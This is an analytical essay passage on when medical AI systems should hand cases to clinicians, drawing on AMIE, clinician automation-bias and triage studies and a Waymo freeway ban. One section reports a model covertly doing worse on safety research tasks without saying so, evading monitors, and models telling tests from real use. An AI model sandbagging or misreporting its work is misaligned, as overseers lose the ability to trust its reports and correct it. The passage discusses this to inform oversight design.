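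The study shows little about whether AMIE can tell when to hand over, because people had already made most of those decisions. Clinic staff had screened out patients who needed emergency care, the researchers had excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints, and everyone was due to see a doctor whatever AMIE concluded. Two patients who should have been excluded reached the chat because the reason recorded for their visit wasn't what they wanted to discuss. As Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet studied how AMIE handles a real emergency.

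AMIE's confidence would have been a poor basis for choosing which patients to hand over. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients and ranked it first for 56%. Its confidence rose as it got more information about the patient, as it did for Oskamp's clinicians, but had no detectable relation to whether AMIE was right. The AMIE analysis was exploratory and covered fewer than 100 patients, so it could have missed a weak relation.

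### What deferral does to the person who receives the case

Researchers often evaluate deferral by simulation, assuming that a clinician who receives a deferred case does as well as one who never had an AI system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians, who chose treatments for patients hospitalised with severe breathing trouble. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none.

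Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For each of the six, a model estimated how likely each of the three conditions was. One randomly chosen group saw all the estimates. For the other group, the researchers hid the wrong ones and displayed the message "the model defers to you". They used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so this model deferred far more accurately than a real one could. (It also withheld a few correct estimates, for realism.) The table covers only the conditions for which the model deferred or would have done:

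| | No AI | Wrong estimate shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong estimates prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones. When told that the model had deferred, they missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% when they had no model. They also missed more diagnoses (46% against 39%), though that difference could be due to chance.

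Tang and Chen cite the study as evidence that deferral "relocates error rather than removing it". That is a little harsh, since clinicians did better when the model deferred than when it showed them a wrong estimate. But the result is worrying for anyone who treats deferral as a safe default, because untreated pneumonia can be more dangerous than an unnecessary antibiotic.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the model's deferral on a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that deferral didn't mean this. The conditions the model did score may also have come to mind more easily. Tiredness could have contributed, since the cases without AI always came first, but in the later cases clinicians improved on the conditions that the model got right. Clinicians who had used such tools before missed hardly any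 more treatments with AI than without it. This is encouraging, though they were also older and more often physicians.

A message that names the missing fact might help, or the model could ask the patient for that fact before involving a clinician. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) points out that most tests of abstention don't distinguish between asking for more information and transferring the case, though the two lead to different next steps. A message also helps only if the clinician reads it, and in 16 of the 60 surveys that the Boston doctors completed, they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment.

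### Three driverless cars in one construction closure

A driverless car has no driver to take over, so it must recognise for itself which roads it shouldn't enter. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Similar incidents had happened before, and in a widely shared video one of the cars tried to get past a police traffic break. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including those outside California.

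The ban is a blunt external limit, ruling out every freeway trip, including the great majority that pass no roadworks, because the cars had not reliably recognised the few places where they should stop. Human drivers also follow one another into badly marked closures, so three cars in one closure don't prove that the software is flawed, but a flaw in the software would affect every car that runs it. The pause also shows an advantage of such systems, since one company could take all its cars off freeways within days, faster than any medical board could remove a bad habit from every doctor.

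### How AI systems differ from doctors

Developers can measure a model's limits much more precisely than anyone can measure a doctor's. If a doctor refers 80% of the patients who need it, an experiment like Kostopoulou's, with about 24 such patients, could easily give a figure 16 percentage points too high or too low. For a model tested on 2,400 such patients, the margin is about 1.6 points. The developer can then set the threshold for handing over to catch whatever share of hard cases the clinic wants, without having to make the model itself more cautious. Where cases are common and much like those in the test, this is a reason to let the model decide when to hand over, using a threshold chosen by people. But the test has to resemble actual use. In the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, changing the format moved the apparent rate of missed emergencies from 17% to 50%.

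A threshold that works in testing can fail on unfamiliar cases. In the earlier example, a discriminator with a d′ of 2 caught 80 of 100 hard cases and needlessly referred 111 of the 900 manageable ones. Suppose a model does equally well in testing, but the hard cases it later receives are of a new kind that barely raises its uncertainty, and its d′ falls to 0.5. With the same threshold, it catches only 25 of the 100. It also hands over fewer cases in total, 136 per 1,000 instead of 191, which a manager could mistake for an improvement.

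OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests and added monitoring. A system may also change after it has been tested. Halfway through the Boston study, the researchers replaced AMIE's underlying model with a faster one because replies had become slow. They expected only a minimal loss of quality, but a threshold set for the first model might not have suited the second.

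Unfamiliar cases are therefore a reason for external limits that keep a system to the kinds of work people have tested it on. The screening in Boston limited the patients in this way, and the California ban limits the roads. Doctors face unfamiliar cases too, but a licence lets them practise the whole of medicine, partly because training is supposed to prepare them for illnesses they have never seen.

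Copies of a model also share its blind spots. Suppose 1,000 patients have a rare illness that one doctor in ten would miss. If each patient sees a different doctor, about 100 will go undiagnosed. If each then sees a second, independent doctor, that number falls to about 10. If instead one AI model sees all 1,000 patients, and there is a one in ten chance it has this blind spot, the expected number of missed patients is still 100, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000, and a second opinion from another copy won't change that number.

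ChatGPT Health's errors clustered in roughly this way. When the asthma patient was described by symptoms alone, it chose too low a triage level in 15 of 16 versions, so asking again would hardly have helped. Other companies' models often gave the same answer, so switching supplier may not help much either. The physician who reviewed the answers, however, thought this one defensible. Doctors with similar training also make some of the same mistakes, but seldom all of them at once.

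When copies of an AI system share a blind spot, it is better to trigger the handover from a different source, such as a blood test or a nurse's observation, so that the same flaw doesn't cause both the error and the failure to hand over. But a thousand identical errors are easier to find than a hundred scattered ones, and a single correction can be applied to every copy.

AI systems compare well with doctors on the last step of a referral, which is handing the patient over. A model loses no fee when it does so, and it has no colleagues to impress. Training that rewards guessing can discourage a model from deferring, much as fees and colleagues' opinions can discourage a doctor, but developers can change how they score a model more easily than a hospital can change how surgeons regard one another. This is a reason to let AI systems enforce their own limits, provided that developers do change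 the scoring.

### When a system does not report its limits sincerely

The failures described so far could all be honest mistakes, like Flamm's about Mrs King. A system might also do worse than it can and not report it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* described how one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and said that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right.

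When a model covertly does a task worse than it could, the problem has little to do with calibration. The model may have no difficulty judging its own ability, so training it to judge better wouldn't help. Nor can anyone use its statements about its limits to set a threshold for handing over. Flamm, by contrast, needed more knowledge or a colleague who had it. A closer medical counterpart is the doctor who knows that a patient needs a specialist but keeps the patient for the fee. Courts can question that doctor under oath and compare the answers with the records.

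For AI systems, the equivalent is to check the work itself rather than the model's account of it. OpenAI found the problem partly by giving the model matched tasks with different stated purposes and comparing the results. Its monitors mostly missed it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes government tests of whether models sabotage safety research, which also examine whether the models can distinguish a test from real use. If a model can, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Because a model may be insincere, it is better to have external triggers for handing over, preferably ones the system can't anticipate, such as random audits.

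External triggers also need testing before a clinic relies on them, even if they seem independent of the model's judgement. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs users to a suicide crisis line. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, it appeared for only 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts, and more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 versions of the case without test results but in none of the 16 with normal results, although the danger was the same.

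### Relying on the model where no rule applies

A system that talks to millions of patients will meet many situations that no rule covers, and sometimes only the system will be in a position to notice a problem. For example, a patient asking about a rash might mention that her new tablets make her faint. She may not meet any written criterion for referral, but a system that considers the whole conversation could still send her to a doctor.

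A model can also write a rule for one patient. In the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, about 60% of the free answers made urgent care depend on something the patient could check or watch for, such as whether tightness in the chest returned within four hours. No guideline could list such conditions for everyone. Once the patient has the instruction, it no longer depends on the model's confidence, but the patient must understand it and be well enough to follow it.

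Developers could add a fixed rule that sends a case to a clinician whenever the model's answer mentions a warning sign, even if the overall advice is reassuring. ChatGPT Health's answer in the asthma case, for example, mentioned the patient's carbon dioxide but then explained it away. The number of needless handovers such a rule would cause is unknown, and it wouldn't help when the answer leaves out the warning sign altogether.

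The evidence doesn't support using a model's judgement as the only safeguard. A model tested by Machcha and colleagues seldom abstained when it should have, and AMIE's confidence didn't indicate how accurate it was. But a model's uncertainty could trigger extra handovers, much as hospital staff can call an emergency team because they are worried about a patient. It would never cancel a handover that a rule requires.

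Some judgement by the model is hard to avoid, because few clinics can afford to have a physician watch every chat. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 cases are hard, and a clinic can review 112 of the 1,000. If it picks them at random, it will find about 11 of the hard ones. If the model picks them, and is only as good as the weak discriminator in the earlier example, the clinic will find 22. It should still choose some of the 112 at random, because otherwise it will never see the mistakes the model made with full confidence.
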